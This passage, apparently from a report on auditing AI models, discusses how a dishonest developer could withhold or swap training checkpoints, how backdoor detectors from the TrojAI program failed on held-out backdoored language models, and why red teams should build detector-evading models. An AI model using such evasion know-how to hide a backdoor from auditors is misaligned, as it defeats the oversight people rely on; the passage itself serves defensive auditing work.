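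This remains a suggestion. The developer normally supplies the checkpoints, so a dishonest one could leave some out or substitute checkpoints from another run. An auditor who collects them during training has better evidence than one who receives them afterwards. Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained might eventually help, but the example that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites is for decision trees.

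### Testing a detector against informed opponents

Xu and colleagues' original detector would have looked reliable if they had tested it just with unexpected attacks. Its weakness appeared only against an attacker who knew how it worked, so an auditor should test a detector against such attackers.

TrojAI kept its test models secret from the teams building detectors, which prevented them from tuning their tools to the answers. But Reese and colleagues say the program explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. Even without an informed opponent, detectors with high scores could do badly on other models. The best detectors from four teams scored perfectly on the official test of backdoored language models. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models left out of the test because their backdoors did not meet its criteria, and in the worst case performance dropped to roughly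 chance.

Before relying on a crosscoder or Diff Mining to audit a model whose developer may be dishonest, an auditor should have a red team build models designed to evade detection. The red team should have full knowledge of the tool, its settings and the reference models. The test should also include clean models, because without them a detector that flags every model would appear to work.
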